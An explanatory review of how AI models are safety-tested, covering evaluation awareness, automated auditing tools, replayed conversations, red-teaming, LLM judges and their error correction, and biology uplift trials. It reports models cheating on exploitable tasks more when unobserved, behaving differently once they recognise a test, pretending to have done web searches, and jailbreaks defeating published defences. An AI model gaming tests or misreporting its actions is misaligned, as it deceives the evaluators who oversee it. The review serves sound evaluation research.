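Models' ability to recognize tests seems to grow with ordinary training. OpenAI found that reasoning about being evaluated increased in o3 and newer models during capability training. Neo Research, a research lab, found that Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

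#### Which way recognition changes the result

A model may behave well only because it knows it is being watched, in which case the assessment would miss a danger. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice told it, in a sentence added at the top of the prompt, that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

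Fable 5.2 cheated on a coding task from TerminalBench 4.0 whose scoring had exploitable flaws, even though nobody had planted a trap. peralice calls these findings very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work and the 34% and 7% figures come from a single scenario. But if the pattern holds more widely, a low rate of cheating on planted traps is weak evidence about how the model behaves on ordinary tasks.

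Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about what the test was for.

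Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose or a false one changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions. This may be compatible with the results for Fable 5.2, because the sentence about measuring behaviour also contained a hint about the purpose.

A wrong guess about the purpose is especially damaging in a templated test. If the pattern suggests the wrong purpose, all 100 variants share the error, and running more only makes the biased score look more precise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity, or how well a test result carries over to real use. The company uses fixed tests alongside monitoring, replays of real conversations and adversarial auditing.

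### From a seed to a score in Petri and Bloom

Evaluators can get more variety than a template offers by having an AI model write the scenarios. Anthropic has released two free tools for this. Petri explores how a model behaves across many situations, and Anthropic has used it to assess every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bloom, which Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. Both work in roughly the same way:

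1. *Seed.* A researcher writes down what to test. A Petri seed is an instruction describing a situation to explore. A Bloom seed describes a behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, and can include example transcripts and settings such as the length of the conversation.
2. *Scenario.* In Petri, a model called the auditor reads the seed and invents the missing details. In Bloom, one stage analyses the behaviour, and the next writes out each scenario in full, including the user's character, the instructions to the tested model and the tools it will have.
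3. *Simulated conversation.* An AI model plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. Petri's auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach. Bloom continues until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. *Scoring.* Another model, the judge, reads the transcript. Bloom's judge rates the behaviour from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Petri's judge rates many qualities, and Anthropic has people review the most concerning transcripts.

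This saves a lot of time. Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to design and generate tests of four behaviours, which they ran on 16 models.

Bloom can also work like a template. At one setting, it writes ten scenarios and four variations of each, for a total of 50 tests. Gupta and colleagues found that some families, each made up of a scenario and its variations, nearly always elicited the behaviour, some almost never did, and the rest gave mixed results. Repeating a scenario unchanged produced the same pattern, which suggests that the variations may add little more than repetition would. The evidence is weak, because scores on a scale from 1 to 10 have little room to differ when their average is near either end. To estimate how strongly scores within a family are correlated, evaluators would have to compare the spread of scores within families with the spread between them.

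### What the checks on generated tests cover

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical ranking, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Opus 4.1 agreed with people best on very high and very low scores, which matters most when a test counts only scores of 7 and above. Both models had an advantage because the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying these models' mistakes. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, about three each, which is too few to show how well the judge scores any one behaviour.

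The team also tested Bloom on models with known behaviors. They instructed Claude models to show ten odd habits, such as flattering users or defending the moral worth of objects, and hid these instructions from the judge. With 50 conversations per model, Bloom clearly separated nine of the ten from the same model without the instructions. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often, so there was no difference for Bloom to detect.

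This was a fairly easy test of sensitivity. Gupta and colleagues used the same description to create each habit and to tell Bloom what to look for. An evaluator testing a new model has no such description of its flaws. A habit that comes from a standing instruction is also likely to appear in many conversations, and these models weren't trying to hide theirs. The results are little evidence of whether Bloom would detect a behaviour with a rare trigger, or one that the model conceals.

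Even for known habits, the result could depend on which model ran the conversations. One of the instructed models grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. It scored about six points higher than the ordinary model when other models simulated the user, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 did. An evaluator who used GPT-5 for this step could easily have missed the habit.

Some shortcuts mattered less. Gupta and colleagues tested whether four Claude models favour themselves when judging between options, and varied the settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the resulting rankings was 0.66 when they changed the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they changed the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they changed how much the evaluating model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased under nearly every setting, so a cheaper test would have been enough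 to identify it but not to rank the other three. Longer conversations tended to reduce the measured bias because the model could take back its first choice, so a one-turn test could raise a false alarm.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a run in which two auditors each tested every model on 181 seeds, and three judge models scored each transcript. Each model received 1,086 scores, but these covered only 181 situations. Anthropic also points out that the absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out a behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. Petri scores can show that one model deceives users more than another on the same seeds, but not how often either would do so in real use or whether a model is above a threshold stated as a rate.

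#### Making generated tests harder to recognise

Anthropic tried to make Petri's scenarios more realistic by rewriting the seeds and adding a filter. The new seeds gave more background and made the opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. The filter is an AI model that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. On Claude models, the new seeds reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 21.7%, the filter by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%.

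Some clues that a scenario is a test have to stay, because a test of whether a model misuses unusual authority must give it that authority, even if that looks suspicious. Making the scenarios more realistic left most misaligned behaviour about as common as before, but several models took drastic action on their own initiative less often. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had overlooked the opportunity, which now came later and was surrounded by routine material. A more realistic test can therefore miss a behaviour that a cruder one would have provoked.

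More computing can improve realism further. In one recent method, the auditor drafts each message several times, and the tested model criticises the drafts and picks the most realistic one. This roughly halved stated awareness of being tested. Concerning behaviour rose slightly in two Claude models and fell slightly in GPT-5.5. When researchers instead used a similar amount of computing for longer audits with many branches, the worst branch showed more concerning behaviour, but the audits were less realistic. Evaluators who want to provoke as many failures as possible in today's models should probably use extra computing for longer audits. Those who suspect that a model behaves well only because it is being tested have more reason to use it for realism.

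### Tests built from real use

Evaluators can avoid most invented details by starting from real conversations. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and an AI grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about tool use. The team used the share of replies showing each kind to forecast how common it would be after release. After release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compared the results with the forecasts. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

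The comparison was OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a fixed set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly 12 times. The fixed set was right seven times, about as good as chance. Prompts that were hard for old models can show how a new model behaves on difficult prompts, but in these cases they were a poor guide to what users would encounter.

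The forecasts of how often misbehaviour would occur were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. That assumption was often nearly right because many rates had hardly changed. Replays were more accurate than the assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed substantially.

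Williams and colleagues badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of their largest forecasting errors came from differences between the software used for replays and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. A retrospective test on GPT-5.1, the first model to show calculator hacking, indicated that an automated search of the replays would have found the behaviour before release. Because the behaviour was fairly common, this is only weak evidence that the search would find rarer ones.

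Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. The team had an AI model simulate the results of the agent's commands for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When they gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past examples of tool results, and read-only access to company services, another model could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids.

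Outside evaluators don't have a company's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and 64% of the time the replays correctly predicted which of two models would behave better. This cheap option gives a rough idea of which problems are common.

Replaying old conversations can't replace tests that provoke dangerous behaviour. Even a large sample will usually miss very rare failures. The conversations also contain only what people asked of older models, and few users will have asked for something those models couldn't do.

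### Fixed attacks, automated attackers and skilled people

A fixed list of attacks is the red-teaming equivalent of a template. It is cheap to run and makes models easy to compare, but developers can train their safeguards against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) re-examined 12 published defences. In the original tests, which used attacks that didn't adapt to the defence, most had attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

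An automated attacker is an AI model or search program that can revise its attempts in response to the answers it gets. Skilled people have still found failures that some automated attacks missed. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people attack defended models using harmful requests from HarmBench. They succeeded on more than 70% of the requests, while the reported success rates of automated attacks against the same defences were below 10%. However, the people could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks sent a single message. This may explain part of the difference, and an automated attacker could also use several messages.

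*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security challenges involving language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Automation was strongest where the attacker had to work systematically through many possibilities. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, successful manual attacks were about five times faster than automated ones. Only about 5% of the users automated their attacks, and they may have been more skilled than the rest, so automation may not explain the whole difference in success rates.

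The hours testers spend matter as much as their skill. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. AISI's experts tested each for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests, here about biological misuse. They needed about ten minutes to find one for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. A one-hour exercise by the same team would have found the first jailbreak and missed the second.

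Suppose experts need seven hours on average to find a failure, and are equally likely to succeed in any hour. They would then find it within one hour only 13% of the time, and within seven hours 63% of the time. For a 95% chance, they would need about 21 hours. These figures are only illustrative, since a single search can't establish an average, and less experienced testers would probably need longer. As safeguards improve, a test of fixed length will miss more of the remaining failures, so finding none means little unless the evaluators report how many hours they spent and how skilled the testers were.

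## Automated graders in place of human judgement

An automated attacker can make 10,000 attempts at a single harmful request. People can't read that many answers to decide which were harmful, so evaluators leave most of the grading to programs and AI models. A poor grader can miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones, and the final score doesn't show either error.

### Programs, AI models and experts

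A program works well for grading tasks with a result it can check, such as a secret string or code that must pass a set of tests. It costs almost nothing and grades the same answer the same way every time. It fails when its rule doesn't match what the evaluators want to measure. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests, counted refusals by searching for phrases from an earlier study. The list includes "I cannot" but also "avoid", "regret" and "Hello!". This rule would count a response as a refusal even if it explained how to make a poison and told the reader to avoid inhaling it.

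An AI judge can mark free text against written criteria, but factors unrelated to those criteria can affect its verdict. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, cite findings that models rate their own answers too highly and prefer longer answers whatever their quality. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) asked judges which of two answers was better and then swapped the order. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, changed 32% of its verdicts, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7%.

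Other graders are usually checked against expert judgements, but experts also disagree with each other. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared AI safety research proposals, and their estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed their differences. It rose to 68% after discussion, counting only the judgements they felt strongly about. Some apparent grader errors may therefore be errors in the human labels.

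### Automatic tests compared with human review

In software, a program and a person can easily grade the same piece of work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source projects, and a model solves one if its fix passes the project's tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed fixes by five models from 2024 and 2025. They reviewed 265 model fixes that had passed the tests, 31 that had failed, and 47 fixes by human developers that the projects had accepted. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each fix.

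The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate therefore scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the automatic ones. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

For a risk assessment, only part of that gap matters. The maintainers rejected some fixes because the code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but an attacker doesn't care whether a working exploit is well written. They rejected others because the fix didn't solve the problem or broke something else. Similar failures in a test of dangerous abilities would be false alarms. METR also notes that the models had one try and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, so the gap doesn't show that the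 models couldn't write acceptable fixes.

The study improves on an earlier METR comparison, in which METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. But the human fixes in the newer study changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the older one, so the results may not hold for larger changes. Automatic scores rose about ten points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, but METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the difference is no longer significant when the comparison includes only models that led the field when released.

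Tests can also reject good work, which can lead a capability evaluation to miss something a model can do. The 31 failed fixes covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected fix on only one of them. With so few problems, the true share of problems with a wrongly rejected fix could be as high as 18%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from real projects can be too strict, because developers write them to check a particular change rather than to accept every correct solution. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on its own runs of the benchmark, now labels the benchmark "flawed".

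### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

Evaluators who know a grader's sensitivity and specificity can correct the rate it reports. The grader flags the harmful answers it catches, plus the harmless ones it mistakes for harmful:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\text{true rate}) \times (1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

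Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. It works only if the denominator is positive, which means the grader has to do better than guessing.

Lin and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded using an automated judge that other researchers had trained to recognise harmful answers. To check the judge, people labelled 500 answers without seeing its verdicts or knowing which model had written each answer.

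| | Judge flagged the answer | Judge cleared the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People called it harmful | 183 | 3 | 186 |
| People called it harmless | 43 | 271 | 314 |
| Total | 226 | 274 | 500 |

The judge agreed with people on 90.8% of the answers. Its sensitivity was 183 out of 186, or 98.4%, and its specificity was 271 out of 314, or 86.3%. It flagged 45.2% of the answers, and the correction reduces this to the true rate:

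$$\frac{0.452 + 0.863 - 1}{0.984 + 0.863 - 1} = 0.372$$

Here the correction only recovers what people had already found, because the error rates come from the same 500 answers. It becomes useful when evaluators apply those error rates to new answers that nobody has labelled.

Harmful answers were common among these 500. Suppose the same judge marks 10,000 answers from a safer model, and 100 of them are harmful. It flags 98 of those and 1,356 of the 9,900 harmless answers. A developer who relied on the judge would report a harm rate of about 14.5% when the true rate is 1%, and 93% of the flagged answers would be harmless.

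The correction turns 14.5% back into 1%, but only if the specificity is exactly right. An estimate from 314 harmless answers has a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 90%. At the upper end, the corrected rate would be nearly 5%, and at the lower end it would be negative, so evaluators would have to treat it as zero. This judge can therefore show that a model's rate of harmful answers is low, but not whether it is one in 100 or one in 10,000.

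Specificity also depends on the model being tested. In all 43 false alarms, the model refused and then wrote something harmless on the same topic, such as why the request was dangerous. The grader would probably raise few false alarms on a model that refuses in a single sentence, but could raise many more on one that always explains itself.

Comparisons between models can be distorted when an automated judge's error rates differ from one model to another. Suppose an old model and a new one both give harmful answers 5% of the time, and the judge catches 98% of those answers for each. It wrongly flags 3% of the old model's curt refusals but 14% of the new model's longer ones. It will then flag 7.8% of the old model's answers and 18.2% of the new one's. If evaluators correct both scores using the judge's error rates on the old model, they will estimate the new model's harm rate at 16%, more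 than three times the real one.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) tested ways to correct an LLM judge's scores when comparing two models' accuracy in subjects such as law and engineering. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of human labels sometimes exaggerated the difference between the models. Some uncorrected comparisons were accurate, but only because the judge happened to misjudge both models by about the same amount. The most reliable method tested used separate human labels for each model.

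Lin and colleagues argue that the attack success rates they report are upper bounds because their judge tends to err by labeling harmless answers as harmful. That is reasonable for their purpose, since the judge would understate harm only if more than about 89% of answers were harmful. The argument might not hold for a judge with different error rates, or for this judge on other kinds of answers.

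### Judging answers produced by attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automated judges on answers that are especially hard to mark. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. People then rated more than 6,000 of the answers from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four existing judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

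The main comparison used equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each combination of model and attack, so a judge that guessed at random would be right half the time. The real judges did little better. HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of the time on Gemma 27B's. Making a judge stricter or more lenient didn't solve the problem. JailJudge scored a random harmful answer from Llama above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

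These results are much worse than the 90.8% agreement in *SARSteer*, largely because of how the researchers chose the answers. They first ran another judge, StrongREJECT, on every answer the attacks produced, and people labelled only the ones it flagged. This left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. Suppose a test produces 10,000 answers, 9,000 of them plain refusals, and a first judge flags the other 1,000. A second judge that labelled those 1,000 at random and cleared the rest would still be right 95% of the time overall. A judge can therefore agree closely with people on a whole test while giving near-random verdicts on the difficult answers.

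Because of this selection, the study can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. For a risk assessment, that may be the more important number, since nobody would have looked at those answers again. The labels also measured whether the model was willing to help, not whether its help would work, so an answer with malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful.

The tested models were small and open, and all four judges were specialised safety models, so the study provides little evidence of how well a leading general-purpose model would judge another leading model. The researchers left out proprietary models partly because submitting harmful answers for judgement often got accounts suspended.

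Some of the study's figures are also inconsistent. It reports both 6,642 and 6,442 human labels, though the two batches it describes add up to 6,642. It also swaps two percentages, saying that 1,437 harmful answers made up 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones 22%. People actually considered 78% of the labelled answers harmless, even though StrongREJECT had flagged every one. The study gives the judges' average accuracy across all requests as 57% in one place and 53% in another, but both figures are close to chance, so the main finding stands.

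#### Attacks that benefit from the judge's mistakes

False alarms matter most for attacks that keep trying until a judge reports success. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks in this study, makes small random changes to a request and collects up to 10,000 answers. With that many answers, even a judge that rarely raises a false alarm will probably flag some harmless ones. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but it ranked last after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful.

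That adjustment is rough because it ignores harmful answers that the judge missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more likely that at least one is a real success. For a dangerous ability, a person could read those few answers and check with little effort whether any of them succeeded.

### Why adding judges may not help

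Another inexpensive remedy is to ask several judges and go with the majority. If each judge is right 80% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time, and a majority of five about 94%. But judges often make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, going from one vote to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that when three judges were all wrong about an answer, the fourth could be right as little as 17% of the time. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong.

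Judges can also disagree because they apply different standards. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gave the same answers to six judges from different developers. Of the English answers, 300 responded to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, and 56 responded to requests involving violence and other obvious harms.

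The judges agreed 74% of the time on whether the advice was safe. Two judges that each called 90% of answers safe at random would agree more often, 82% of the time. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was −0.04 for the advice and 0.60 for the violent requests, where raw agreement was 92%.

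Alpha can be misleadingly low when nearly all the labels are the same, but here the judges also disagreed about what counts as unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe on the grounds that an AI model shouldn't give it, while other judges accepted it. A majority vote would hide this disagreement. Evaluators would do better to decide whether such advice counts as harm and write that decision into the judge's instructions.

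Clear instructions don't guarantee consistent verdicts either. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked one answer as safe in English but marked its Hindi translation as unsafe for lacking warnings, even though the English version also lacked them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their results can't show which judge was right in any of these cases. The results suggest that relying on an automated judge is safer for obvious harms than for professional advice, where evaluators should expect the verdict to depend on the choice of judge.

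### How many human labels a judge can save

To correct a judge's score, evaluators need a *calibration set*, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have marked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty from this sample in the final result. With *o* as the observed rate, *t* as the corrected rate, *s* as sensitivity and *c* as specificity, the standard error is approximately

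$$SE = \frac{1}{s+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{o(1-o)}{n} + (1-t)^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + t^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}$$

Here *n* is the number of answers that only the judge marks, and the calibration set contains *m*₀ harmless and *m*₁ harmful answers. Running the judge on more answers is cheap, but it shrinks only the first term under the root, and shrinking the other two takes more human labels. When harm is rare, *t* is close to zero and the uncertainty about specificity dominates, so people should mostly label harmless answers. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten answers of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

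Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and people have labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers. If a third of the answers in the test are harmful, the 95% interval for that share is about 21 percentage points wide, however many answers the judge marks. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than ten points. But the judge there flags 30% of answers, the same share it would flag if none were harmful, and the interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. When they used real comparisons between chatbots, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

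Instead of using the judge, people could label a random sample of the test answers and calculate the rate of harmful answers directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge gives a more precise result for the same number of human labels. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, the judge doesn't help at any rate of harm unless both are above about 85%. At 90%, it helps only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. If 1% of answers are harmful, both must be about 99% for the judge to help.

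Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on the chatbot comparisons, and none was good enough to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. Whether to use a judge or people therefore depends on the task as well as the judge.

With this correction, the calibration set doesn't need the same share of harmful answers as the test. Evaluators can add harmful answers to measure the judge's sensitivity, which would be difficult if they had to wait for a safe model to produce them. The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on both sets, so the added answers should resemble what the tested model would write.

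#### The limit when the judge is no better than the model

Dorner and colleagues found a more general limit on methods that use a small random sample of human labels to remove the bias from a large number of AI verdicts. If the AI judge agrees with the human labels no more often than the tested model gives a correct or safe answer, these methods can't cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The largest possible fractional reduction equals the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, and that square can't exceed one half in this situation.

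A judge weaker than the models it marks can reverse their ranking. If the judge uses its own answers to yes-or-no questions as the answer key, it marks a model wrong whenever the model correctly disagrees with it. If every model also gets right everything the judge gets right, the best model disagrees with the judge most often and gets the lowest score. Ranking errors are possible even when a judge usually agrees with people. A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time on every model could still raise one model's score by 10 points and lower another's by 10, so it is certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points.

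In safety tests, the limit can apply even to a capable judge, because a model's score is the share of its answers that are safe. A model that answers safely 99% of the time scores higher than the judge in *SARSteer*, which would agree with people on about 86% of that model's answers. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, the judge could save up to 68% of the human labels on the original 500 answers, more than a third of which were harmful. If 1% of the answers were harmful, it could save only about 6%.

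Dorner and colleagues also calculated the possible savings for real judges on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. The savings were usually below one half, and often far below on MMLU. Judges that chose a single answer saved more than half only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit doesn't apply when an answer is much easier to check than to produce, as can be the case with a software exploit.

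Evaluators can also reduce the number of labels they need by using the judge's verdicts to choose which answers people label. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the judge has the error rates from *SARSteer*. If people spend about three quarters of their labels on answers the judge flagged and the rest on answers it cleared, they need less than a quarter as many labels as with a random sample. For rare harms, an imperfect judge saves the most work when used this way. Evaluators need the labels on cleared answers to detect the judge's misses.

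### Newer models as judges

Newer models are not automatically better graders. *TASTE*, published in August 2026, tested models on a difficult task, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs whose proposals differed by at least two points on a five-point scale and about which the researchers felt strongly. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

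Random guessing on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%. Almost all the models scored within that range, and Fable 5 was at its edge. The test is therefore too small to show whether newer models judge these proposals better or worse than older ones.

Better elicitation might raise the scores. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Baig and colleagues also found that Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those are part of the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues suspect that on such pairs models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question.

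*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) offers firmer evidence that a more powerful model can be a worse judge. It took 23 pairs of AI systems for which people had a clear favourite and checked how many verdicts each judge needed to pick that favourite reliably. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which are small and cheap, needed 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs. Human voters needed 50 or more on eight pairs. Anthropic's larger models did not reliably pick the human favourite on some pairs (six for Sonnet and eight for Opus), however many verdicts the researchers used. The cheaper models were more accurate judges of these systems, but nobody could have known that without the human votes.

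## Question tests in place of trials with people

Even when graded perfectly, an answer shows only what a model can write. Misuse also takes a person, who has to ask the right questions, recognise bad advice and do the work. To judge the danger, evaluators need to know how much more people achieve with the model than without it, which researchers call *uplift*. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on an early pilot, uses the term "real uplift" only when a beginner becomes able to do a complex technical task competently.

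Evaluators can express uplift as a ratio or as a difference. If 1% of people succeed without the model and 3% with it, the ratio is 3 and the difference is two percentage points. Among 1,000 people who try, the model adds 20 successes. An increase from 20% to 60% has the same ratio but adds 400, so a ratio is hard to interpret without the baseline success rate.

A randomised trial measures uplift directly. Evaluators randomly assign people to work with either the model and the internet or the internet alone. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so if their results differ by more than luck would explain, the model is the likely cause. Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't would mix the model's effect with other differences between them.

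### Why developers use questions instead

A trial needs participants, supervision, ethics approval and time, but once experts have written a set of questions, a developer can run it on every new model in hours. In biology, a common choice is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks expert-level questions about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding that a leading 2025 model beat 94% of expert virologists on this test, even in their own specialities.

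Developers still rely on this test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places its model among the highest scorers, based on only the 107 of 279 questions that don't need images. It describes the result as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Other tests have the model do simulated work on a computer, such as a design problem. These tests are closer to practice but still leave out the user.

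A high score is evidence of uplift only if people can get the knowledge out of the model and turn it into practical results. Two trials published in February 2026 examined these steps.

### What novices achieved with the models

Zhang and colleagues studied whether novices could get biological knowledge from AI models. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of questions and computer tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, and experts without AI scored 22.2%.

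Across all eight sets, Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The study assigned conditions at random for the 47 participants who did the computer tasks, but the ten who answered most of the written questions alternated between working with and without AI.

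In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the second step in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI for eight weeks on harmless tasks that model parts of making a virus. The AI group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a participant was in.

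Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the trial found no significant uplift on its main measure.

The result surprised people who had studied the question. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict it. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, expected 8% and 16%. Expert opinion was evidently a poor way to predict results in the lab from scores on question tests.

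### What the null result rules out

The trial doesn't show that AI had no effect. With only nine successes in total, the interval includes both a reduction by three quarters and an increase to 2.6 times the rate without AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculate that, at the rate they saw without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

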